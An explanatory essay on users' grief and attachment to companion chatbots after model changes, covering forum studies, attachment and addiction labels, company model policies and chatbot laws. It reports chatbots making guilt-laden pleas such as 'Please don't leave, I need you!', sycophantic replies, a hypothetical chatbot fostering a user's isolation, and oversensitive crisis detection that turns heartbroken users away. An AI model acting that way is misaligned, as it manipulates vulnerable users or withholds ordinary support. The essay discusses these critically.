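*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas and his colleagues measured how users reacted to two chatbot changes. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority, which later fined the company, raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

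The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative and identified its dominant emotion, such as anger, sadness or enjoyment. They also recorded whether posts explicitly expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20 percent for Replika and 15 percent for ChatGPT also used terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

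The rise in negative posts reflects more than grief. A negative post could come from a customer angry about losing a feature he paid for, or from a man who feels rejected by his AI girlfriend. Posts about loss are therefore better evidence of grief than the overall rise in negative posts. Even these show only the language people used, as De Freitas points out, and nobody assessed the people who wrote them.

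Forum users also choose whether to post. De Freitas thinks they are more likely to be heavy users and to react more strongly than the average person. An update can also change who posts. Suppose 100 people post in an ordinary month, 13 of them negatively, and the update brings in 40 unhappy people who had never posted before. Then 53 of the 140 posters, or 38 percent, would be negative, even if none of the regulars felt worse. This is an extreme case, but the percentages alone can't rule it out.

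The shift may have been larger for Replika because it focuses on intimate relationships, whereas many people on a ChatGPT forum presumably use ChatGPT for work and had no companion to lose. It may also have been larger because Replika's users had no advance warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before releasing it. Two updates are too few to separate these explanations.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Its statistical model estimated how each Reddit community's posts changed when a disruption began, using other communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these reactions were worse when a change removed features that sustained the relationship, or when the company did little to help users through the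 transition.

The average rise partly reflects how the study selected events. Unless users lost the companion altogether, the researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, which excluded changes that users accepted quietly. This selection has less effect on the comparison among the 30 events, which suggests that companies can make a loss easier or harder to bear. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, particularly among the more attached participants. A warning gives people time to prepare, but it may also convey that the company expects them to mind.

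### How to grieve for a chatbot

Users can feel differently about the same update depending on what they think has happened. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed posts from five Reddit communities about the end of relationships with companion chatbots. People who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who thought the change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, and those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

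Choosing to leave does not always bring relief, though. One married man had spent more and more time role-playing a prince with a female knight who protected him, and uninstalled the app for his family's sake. He knew she was "just lines of code", but felt empty and broken afterwards.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted to design better endings, so they had to decide what good grieving looks like. One school of grief psychology encourages mourners to keep a bond with the dead, for example through mementos. The researchers thought this could deepen dependence on a chatbot. They preferred a model by Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut in which mourners alternate between facing the loss and attending to their changed lives. The researchers' designs steer users towards other people. One design is a cloud-shaped companion with a life cycle, so users know from the start that it will end.

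By this standard, a widow who rereads her husband's letters may be grieving well, while a woman who rereads her companion chatbot's messages may be making herself worse. Treating them differently could be justified because a company can keep selling the second woman new messages. But this is a judgement about which bonds are worth keeping, and forum posts can't show whether it is right.

### The forum's own rules

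Users have made some norms for themselves. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 posts from the Reddit forum of that name, which then had more than 27,000 members. The forum's moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, saying it tends to derail the community. The ban allows members to talk about their love without first having to answer the objection, often held by outsiders, that love for a chatbot makes sense only if there is somebody there to love.

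In many posts, members ask directly what they are allowed to feel. One member, who had felt alone for years, wanted "to be told its okay" and to hear that falling in love with an AI did not make someone a bad person. The researchers found that 28.5 percent of posts sought validation from the community and 18.6 percent offered support, while only 1.9 percent warned others about risks. These figures are rough because a language model sorted the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's.

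The researchers could collect only the forum's top-ranked posts. This is a serious weakness for learning how members fare, and it makes it hard to interpret the finding that 25.4 percent of posts reported a clear net benefit and 3.0 percent net harm. It matters less for learning about norms, because other members' votes helped put those posts at the top, and readers can learn from the posts that rise which feelings the forum approves of.

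When newcomers introduce themselves, they often stress that they never went looking for an AI partner and that the relationship grew out of a project or a casual chat. One insisted that they had a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job, and that they weren't lonely. Newcomers defend the relationship this way, but they also accept part of the outsiders' rule, that seeking out an AI partner because of loneliness would be embarrassing.

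About one post in six concerned model updates and loss. Members treated grief as fitting, and many also treated the loss as something to work on. They advised each other to save old conversations, write down the companion's style of speaking and keep up small daily rituals. One had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to the old model. OpenAI did bring GPT-4o back, so hoping for its return was not foolish. But when forum members validate grief and also keep suggesting fixes, they may prolong the fixing cycles that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe.

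### Blaming the filter

After Replika removed erotic role-play, users who made advances got scripted, corporate-sounding refusals. Reissman's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes research by Arelí Rocha, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, who read several years of posts on Replika's Reddit forum. Many users decided that a filter was overwriting their companion's words and that the companion would not have wanted to send them such messages. They told each other to be gentle with their Replikas and reassure them that the refusals were not their fault.

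This is reappraisal, and other users supply it. A man who thinks his Replika has rejected him has reason to feel hurt. If he instead thinks the company has gagged her, he can feel protective of her and angry with the company. The flight attendant who imagined that a difficult passenger was frightened of flying did the same kind of emotion work. Rocha's users were also expected to comfort the companion while they were upset themselves.

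The belief in a separate companion outlasted Replika's filter. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the My Boyfriend is AI forum. Participants generally saw model changes as outside forces acting on their companions, almost as though the company were silencing them. Users can keep this belief even after a chatbot gives its own account of the bond. One forum member grieved for their old companion after reporting that GPT-5 had said it was not the same being and would not pretend to be.

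One survey respondent preferred GPT-5's less overblown manner, and another was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". In the forum as a whole, Lee and colleagues found that sentiment changed only slightly when GPT-5 came out, but then gradually declined, whereas it had been rising before. De Freitas and his colleagues found a clear rise in negative posts on a different forum. The two results are compatible because Lee's team averaged the emotional tone of words in both posts and comments, so comforting replies could partly offset a sad post.

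The forum's power over its members is easy to exaggerate. Lee's survey respondents said they had the most influence on their own relationship, followed by the companion, the AI company (OpenAI), the online community, and finally their friends and family. However, people may not notice how much a community affects them, and 43 respondents are too few to represent the forum's members.

Members also disagree about what a companion is, and they can face ridicule for believing too much about it, even in a community that shelters them from ridicule for loving an AI. One interviewee described two camps, one that thinks a companion only reflects what people put into it and another that suspects there is a little more to it. Another interviewee said that people who discuss signs of "emergent" behaviour on Reddit are often told that they are mentally ill and should "go touch grass".

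### What outsiders think

Most people start out sceptical that a chatbot can be a good companion. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum to talk for 15 minutes to a Replika called Jackie. Participants first read a description of Jackie as either a mindless program or a companion with thoughts and feelings. After the conversation, they rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two seven-point scales. Jackie averaged 3.29 for the potential to inspire or fulfil someone and 2.55 for the potential to make someone feel in step with a caring companion, both below the midpoint of 4. Describing Jackie as having thoughts and feelings raised the second rating somewhat, but not the first.

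Similarly, the earlier study found that regular users of companion chatbots were much more positive about humanlike chatbots than non-users were. But this gap has at least two possible causes. People who like the idea of an AI companion are more likely to get one, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for ten months is judging an experience that non-users haven't had. Neither study asked about grief. A better comparison would ask users and non-users the earlier questions about Dan's breakup, but tell some of them that he had lost a chatbot companion or a cat instead of a girlfriend.

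Users encounter the outsiders' rule mostly through mockery. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) quotes a young adult who watched videos ridiculing people who use AI for emotional support. The comments said these people turn to AI because nobody loves them, and the participant began to wonder "whether what I was doing was okay". In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), someone deleted their post within two hours because people were calling them psychotic and recommending a therapist. They had also received death threats.

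Many users therefore keep their companions secret. One of Lee's interviewees told her adult children that she used AI for business. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found that users hid their relationships so that friends and family would not call them delusional, and that meeting others like themselves online reduced the stigma. Secrecy makes disenfranchised grief worse, because people who never knew about the companion can't offer sympathy when it's gone. Members of the My Boyfriend is AI forum argue that ridicule makes isolated people more isolated. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the relationships are good for them.

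### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers also disagree about what to call the bond. In psychology, people who are attached to someone want to stay close to that person, turn to them for comfort in distress, draw enough security from them to explore the world, and suffer when separated from them. Fondness or frequent use alone does not amount to attachment. Addiction to a behaviour involves losing control over it, letting it crowd out other things in life, or continuing despite real harm.

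A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied these definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), the review found that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies did not demonstrate either attachment or addiction. The review describes a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

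The review is a useful check on loose language, but it is a narrative review of a small selection of studies. The records of the original search were lost, so the researchers verified each study again and did not claim to have found every relevant one. The review covers work up to 2025, so it leaves out the comparison of 30 disruptions. Its conclusion is limited to what the studies demonstrated, so some users could still be attached or addicted.

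De Freitas argues that users already show all four signs of attachment, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 institute. In one study, 14 Replika users stayed close to their companions by making them part of daily routines. In another, users rated their relationship with their Replika as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. But these examples come from different groups of people, and the strict definition requires all four signs in the same bond. The hardest sign to establish is probably the sense of security that helps people explore. Researchers would have to show that the woman in the example faced a difficult day at work more confidently because of her companion, and then lost some of that confidence when it changed.

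The evidence for addiction has a similar gap. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although some researchers have adapted criteria from psychiatry's diagnostic manual. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, and it describes psychotic symptoms as rare. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found that reports of withdrawal and addiction after the loss of a companion came largely from what users wrote online rather than from clinical diagnoses.

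### What a label asks of people

A diagnostic label can set a feeling rule by classifying the feeling. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, for example, describes the grief, anger and distress after Replika's change as "withdrawal-like responses", though it adds that they may not amount to a diagnosis. The term classifies the mourning in users' posts as a symptom. The table applies four labels to the woman who cried for a week and gives the response each seems to call for.

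| Label | What her crying is | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | Mourning | Others comfort her, and she takes the time she needs. |
| Attachment | Distress at separation | She gets her companion back or finds security elsewhere. |
| Addiction | Withdrawal | She resists the urge to go back until it fades. |
| Customer complaint | Dissatisfaction | OpenAI improves the product or she cancels. |

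Under the American psychiatric manual, a doctor can diagnose an adult with prolonged grief disorder only if at least a year has passed since the death of someone close. The rule protects newly bereaved people from a diagnosis, but it also gives them a date to worry about. It does not cover the loss of a chatbot, so people who grieve for a chatbot have no official standard for how long grief should last, and their forum, their family and any chatbot they ask can each give them a different one.

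A label also affects who people think should change. If the woman is addicted, the obvious remedy is for her to use the chatbot less, although critics could also blame the company for making it addictive. De Freitas uses "attachment" more favourably. He told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, and that the danger is what the company may do to them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found both attachment to the model and practical reliance on it. A user who loves the old model and also needs it for work fits at least two rows of the table, and might object to OpenAI's decision on either ground.

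Whether a user is seen as bereaved, attached or addicted makes the most difference when a companion returns. One member of the My Boyfriend is AI forum called the day GPT-4o came back one of the five best days ever. A friend who thought of this person as bereaved or attached would be glad, but one who thought of them as addicted would see a relapse.

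## What do company policies and laws already require?

Anyone who writes rules about attachment to chatbots has to decide, as a psychiatrist does, when an attachment becomes a problem. AI companies have done this in written instructions for their models, and some of those instructions state feeling rules more openly than the models' replies do. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the subject. American state laws on companion chatbots deal with suicide, deception and children, but don't stop a chatbot from telling an adult that three weeks of crying is too long.

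### What OpenAI wrote about love and loneliness

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October had a section called "Respect real-world ties", which prohibited any relationship with a user that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The section had the highest of five levels of authority, so neither users nor developers who build apps on OpenAI's models could override it.

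OpenAI illustrated the section with pairs of replies, one acceptable and one not. The table's last column gives the feeling rule each acceptable reply seems to imply.

| What the user says | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Implied rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are developing romantic feelings for the chatbot. | "It's natural to feel a sense of closeness" | "you mean the world to me" | Such feelings are fine while the rest of life goes on as before. |
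| They feel a little lonely tonight. | "I'm here if you'd like to talk" | "You are so special to me." | Loneliness deserves attention, and a chatbot may provide it. |
| They may stop talking to all their friends. | "Taking a little break when you're upset can be okay" | "People can let you down." | Frustration with friends is understandable but shouldn't end in withdrawal. |
| They aren't sure they still like their boyfriend. | "Only you can decide what's right for you" | "Honestly? Yes." | Doubt about a partner is something to explore before acting on it. |

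The first acceptable reply comes very close to an explicit feeling rule, because it gives the kind of permission that Hochschild's definition describes. It permits romantic feelings for ChatGPT if they "don't impact your real-life relationships" or cause the user to withdraw from what matters in life. This condition is strict if a user takes it literally, because most strong feelings affect other relationships. A married man who thinks about his AI companion over dinner might conclude that he has broken the rule.

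The same reply doesn't tell the user whether ChatGPT has feelings in return. It is gentler than Phi-4's flat denial, but it would not have helped the woman who concluded that her companion probably loved her.

Surprisingly for a section on real-world ties, the acceptable reply about loneliness doesn't mention other people. It offers to talk about whatever is on the user's mind or about something else. This treats loneliness as a discomfort to soothe rather than a reason to seek company. That may be right for a first reply, but a model that learned only from this example might never suggest spending time with other people.

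The reply about the boyfriend continues with a question about when things started to change. That is reasonable when the user has said almost nothing about him. But the same reply would be little help to the exhausted wife whose husband refuses counselling.

OpenAI also banned the model from "proactively" escalating emotional closeness, for example by starting to flirt. That wording does not rule out ChatGPT playing a user's boyfriend at her request. The broader ban would still apply if the relationship began to make her lose interest in other people, but a model can hardly judge that from one message.

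### Valid feelings and worrying ones

The mental health section of the 2025 Model Spec told the model to acknowledge users' feelings without judgement and help them feel heard, and not to concentrate on "fixing" the problem. It also ruled out diagnoses, unrealistic reassurances and pretending to know what the user is going through. This section had a lower authority level than the one on real-world ties, so a developer could explicitly override it.

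In one sample, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without anyone noticing. The acceptable reply calls the user's feelings "valid" but says starvation is not a healthy solution. The father in Hochschild's example made the same distinction about his rage at the baby.

In another sample, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants to fly to Iceland the next day and "connect the final dots". The acceptable reply suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, while the unacceptable one celebrates the user's energy and looks for flights. OpenAI presents this as a case of mania, and few people would object to the advice. But it shows that the company's rules can treat pleasant feelings as a warning sign, as well as painful ones.

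OpenAI wanted its models to stay neutral on most moral questions and to present different cultural perspectives, because it thought an assistant should help humanity and not shape it. The sample replies about feelings don't present different perspectives. When a user asks whether it is okay to have romantic feelings for the chatbot, it replies that closeness is natural, although many people disagree. A list of perspectives would probably be a poor response to someone who has just confided an embarrassing feeling, but without one, a company that tried to avoid moral influence still had to choose which feelings to call natural.

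### The 2026 revision

OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 text, so those sample replies are evidence of its position that year, not of the current wording. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, though he regretted that OpenAI had treated passages on kindness and loving humanity as matters of style and removed them.

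Care is one of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. The difficulty is deciding which emotional norms are relevant. Mourners in Santiago and Chicago may disagree about how openly to grieve, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that several models portrayed such differences poorly.

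In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may mention this, but should not treat its guess about what the user will later want as a decision the user has already made. If the man whose girlfriend left asks for help with a furious message to her, the model could point out that he may feel differently tomorrow and then help him write it. The warning still implies that anger is a poor basis for action, but leaves him free to disagree.

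The revision also covers how a model should use what it remembers. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model should not mention context "merely because it is available", and should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them. Under the new rule, before bringing up a user's panic attacks again in a conversation about coursework, a model would have to weigh the usefulness of its advice against the risk of misreading the user.

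Cornelißen also notes OpenAI's own admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### When attachment counts as a warning sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also describes "emotional reliance" on ChatGPT as a concerning pattern of use. One example is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Strong affection does not meet this definition unless it comes at the expense of something else in the person's life. The woman who cried for a week after her companion changed would probably meet it if she had stopped seeing her sister. If she hadn't, the answer would depend on whether a week of crying counts as damage to her well-being or as ordinary grief.

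OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of heightened attachment, as did 0.03 percent of messages. The company warns that conversations this rare are hard to count. If 1,500 people in a million really are attached in this way, a detector that is right about 99 percent of people with and without this attachment would correctly flag 1,485 people and wrongly flag 9,985 others. OpenAI does not give its detector's error rates, so the true share could be well above or below its estimate.

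In the published sample exchange, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and tells them they "deserve connection with others too". It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question is friendly and may well be useful, but by Hochschild's test it implies a feeling rule, because it treats a preference for AI as something that needs explaining.

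OpenAI reported large improvements after it trained a new version of GPT-5 on this guidance. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, an automated test rated 97 percent of the new version's replies as compliant, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. Clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesired replies from the new version than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies fell by about 80 percent in ordinary use. These figures are good evidence that training can change which norm a chatbot conveys. They don't show that users became less dependent or saw more of their friends, because OpenAI measured only the replies.

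The clinicians also disagreed fairly often about which replies were desirable. Across the three areas they rated (self-harm, emotional reliance, and severe symptoms such as psychosis), they reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. So for roughly one reply in four, a company has to choose which expert's judgment to follow.

OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models, and the first benchmarks appeared in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that ChatGPT should encourage their offline relationships.

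OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A chatbot's plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" would presumably violate this commitment. An hour of sympathetic conversation with a lonely user is harder to classify, because someone has to decide whether it was beneficial.

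OpenAI's policies don't require ChatGPT to keep repeating that it is software. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay about ChatGPT's manner, says that when a user asks ChatGPT how it is doing, it will probably answer that it is doing well. The essay treats this as ordinary small talk and says that constant reminders that ChatGPT is "just" a language model become tiresome and distracting.

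### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic uses a different test in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, which would rule out saving something to say for when a user tries to leave.

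Two invented users show how Anthropic's test differs from OpenAI's definition. A housebound man with no close relatives talks to a chatbot every evening and, on reflection, is glad he does. He passes both tests, since he has few relationships for the chatbot to displace. A married man who has gradually stopped talking to his wife is equally glad of his AI companion. OpenAI's definition would flag him because he has withdrawn from his wife. Anthropic's test would seem to let him continue. Claude would still have reason to bring up his wife, because the constitution elsewhere describes fostering isolation as corrosive.

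Reflection is also not a fully independent check. If a chatbot has told the married man for months that his feelings are valid, its replies may have influenced the judgement Anthropic asks him to make.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that Anthropic doesn't impose its own idea of what is good for people. It adds that people often see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Most people would agree, but this doesn't settle many questions about feelings, and the constitution doesn't list appropriate feelings or say how long they should last. Past generations also passed on the belief that boys shouldn't cry in front of others, so Claude has to decide which parts of that wisdom to keep.

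Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics "even if requested", and says Claude should simply follow it because it has low potential for harm and plausibly a business reason. If an employee tells a company's assistant that her father died three weeks ago, and the assistant replies that it can't talk about that, the reply conveys a display rule that she should keep her grief out of this conversation, though not a rule about how she should grieve.

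The document remains on Anthropic's website, where Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. It covers the company's general-access models but not some specialised ones. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports how Claude performs in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy. Neither evaluation measures whether people rely on Claude in ways they would endorse.

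Companion chatbot companies have restricted children's use more than they have changed what their chatbots say to adults. In November 2025 Character.AI banned people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and Replika is for adults only. An age limit protects children from a possessive character but doesn't change what that character tells adults about love.

### California and New York

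California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025. ZwillGen, an American law firm, links the law to lawsuits alleging that chatbots had facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement before safety. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, describes the bill as a response to the risk of emotional manipulation by companion chatbots, particularly in how they respond to self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

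California's companion chatbot law requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and they have extra duties towards users they know to be minors. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) adds that operators must report to the state every year and that people can sue for damages. Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and the reports begin on 1 July 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*.

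None of these rules governs what a chatbot tells an adult about ordinary feelings. A chatbot can lawfully say "I would never leave you" if the user knows that software wrote it. The law's main duties concern self-harm and pretending to be human, so they don't cover the guilt appeals that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, even though those appeals are emotionally manipulative. They also don't cover a recovery score that treats any remaining sadness as a sign that recovery is incomplete.

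The crisis duty could still indirectly influence norms about ordinary feelings. An operator that fears a lawsuit has good reason to make its crisis detector oversensitive, since a missed crisis could cost it far more than an unnecessary referral. Most of the models that Lv and colleagues tested were already oversensitive, and if companies make them more so, more heartbroken users will get a crisis number when they only wanted to talk. No study has measured whether SB 243 has had this effect, which may be acceptable if it helps reach people in danger.

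California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines a companion chatbot partly by what it is "capable of", which includes meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many interactions. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can plainly do both, so the law may cover them. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* quotes an exemption for bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance. People also use general assistants for other things, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. This reading fits the evidence that companionship often develops in conversations that began for another purpose.

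New York passed its own law earlier in 2025, with a slightly narrower definition than California's. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history and to start exchanges unprompted, while California's does not. New York requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it runs long.

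The two states therefore have different rules for a Replika user who knows that his companion is software. California doesn't require the app to remind him if he is an adult and the app wouldn't mislead a reasonable person, but New York requires a reminder even then. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning that reminders may distress isolated users applies mainly to New York's law, which doesn't specify whether the reminder should be kind.

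### Rules about manipulation, data and dependence

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. These rules apply to both general assistants and companion chatbots, and harm that builds up over time can count.

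The threshold for significant harm is high, however. In the farewell experiments, the plea "I need you" kept people in the chat less than half a minute longer than a plain farewell did, which is too little to count. A case would be stronger if a companion chatbot made someone feel guilty every evening for a year, until they lost their job or their friends. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot caused the loss, which is hard to do, as the research on loneliness shows.

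In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, 5 million euros for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and for failing to check ages properly. The fine had little to do with feelings, but the authority's earlier intervention against Replika set off the change that left many users mourning their companions. So a regulator can cause grief even when its rules don't address it, and data protection law did not require anyone to help users through the loss.

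Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require providers of human-like AI to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. Someone would have to define how much emotion is extreme, and a company's software would then apply that definition to all its users.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit the harm companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The order collects information but sets no standard for the chatbots' replies.

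Professional guidance has concentrated on whether chatbots can replace treatment. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association advised people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy and called for measures to prevent unhealthy dependence on them. Neither users nor companies are required to follow the advisory. It also does not address what a chatbot should tell someone who doesn't need treatment and only wants to know whether it's normal to miss a former partner a year after a breakup.

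### One reply or a whole year

The rules also differ in whether they apply to a single reply or to what happens over months.

| Rule | Who must follow it | General assistants included? | Single reply or effects over time? | Ordinary emotional norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 version) | OpenAI's models, including in other companies' apps | Yes | Both | Covered, mostly through sample replies |
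| OpenAI's guidance on reliance | ChatGPT | Yes | Defines a pattern over time but tests replies | Covered for attachment to the chatbot |
| Anthropic's constitution | General-access Claude models | Yes | Mainly effects over time | Covered by general principles |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Probably | Mainly single replies | Left alone |
| New York's law | Operators of AI companions | Only if they fit a narrower definition | Single replies, with reminders in long conversations | Left alone |
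| EU ban on manipulation | Companies that supply or use AI | Yes | Either, if the harm is significant | Left alone below that threshold |

A rule about single replies is easier to enforce, because an inspector can send a message and read the answer. But it can miss a norm that builds up through repetition. If a chatbot tells a woman every evening for ten months that her friends don't understand her as well as they should, an inspector might find each reply sympathetic and harmless. To notice the pattern, the company would have to monitor her conversations as a whole, including some of the most private things she has written.

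## Who should decide what a chatbot implies about feelings, and by what guidelines?

A company or regulator can't judge whether a year of sympathetic replies has harmed someone without a view of which feelings and attachments are healthy, and people disagree about that. Nobody would have to settle that disagreement if chatbots could stay neutral on it.

Suppose Ruth, who looks after a husband with dementia, tells a chatbot that it is the only one who understands her. If it replies that it is glad to be there for her, it implies that it is fine for a chatbot to hold that place in her life. If it asks about her friends, it implies that a person should hold it instead. If it ignores the remark and returns to her earlier question about her husband's medication, she may conclude that she shouldn't have said it.

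### Could a chatbot stay neutral?

*Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) objects to chatbots that soothe people by default, arguing that emotions carry information and move people to act. Grief can show a woman how much she valued what she has lost. If a boss denies someone a promotion because of her gender, a colleague's anger may lead him to complain, and a chatbot that calms him may prevent the complaint. A friend who knows he rarely stands up for himself might encourage his anger instead. A chatbot often lacks that knowledge, and nobody can hold it responsible if it judges wrongly.

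They conclude that conversational AI should not regulate emotions, though they allow that validation may help in psychotherapy or education. Their criticism of automatic soothing is convincing, but it doesn't give the chatbot a neutral way to reply to Ruth. Withholding sympathy would also affect her feelings, and a flat answer at that hour could hurt more than a clumsy, kind one.

The chatbot could ask Ruth whether she wants comfort, advice or just someone to listen. That leaves more of the decision to her than guessing would. Asking what she wants to *feel* is riskier, because it treats feelings as something to choose, which is also a feeling rule. A new widow might well be offended if a chatbot asked how sad she wanted to be.

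The chatbot could also present several norms. It could tell Ruth that some people in her position feel angry and others resigned, and that families disagree about how much a wife owes a sick husband. This would often be an improvement, because language models show little variety when asked about emotions. But the chatbot would still have to choose which views to mention, and Ruth may not want to hear several opinions in the middle of the night.

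Advising users on what to do raises a further difficulty. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) considers what a sympathetic bystander should tell a victim of injustice whose anger will make her situation worse. Srinivasan writes that "Don't get angry" and "nurse your anger" both contain some truth, but that anyone who says both gives practically incoherent advice. A chatbot can avoid incoherence by describing the conflict, for example by telling a woman that her anger is justified and that showing it may harm her. But it can't tell her what to do without taking a side.

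Chatbots therefore can't be neutral about feelings, but some replies leave users freer to disagree than others. A carer can more easily reject "Many carers feel trapped, though you may not" than "You must feel trapped."

### Whether a feeling fits

Chatbots often tell users that their feelings are valid, which can mean several things. According to Yao, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned in 2000 about a similar ambiguity in the word "appropriate". An emotion is fitting if it represents its object accurately, but whether it is morally proper to feel it is a separate question. Anyone who infers from "it would be wrong to feel this" that the emotion is inaccurate may be committing what D'Arms and Jacobson called the moralistic fallacy. *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a racist joke, which may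 be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

Ruth might envy friends whose husbands are well. Even if she thinks her envy is unkind, it may be fitting, because her friends have something good that she has lost. If a chatbot tells her the envy is unkind, that doesn't show that it is unfitting.

Curry and Cercas Curry add two more questions, about evidence and prudence. Suppose Ruth's brother-in-law promised to come every Saturday and now comes about once a month. Her anger is fitting if he has broken his promise without a good excuse. It is reasonable if she has good evidence of that. Showing it may still be imprudent if he would respond by staying away altogether.

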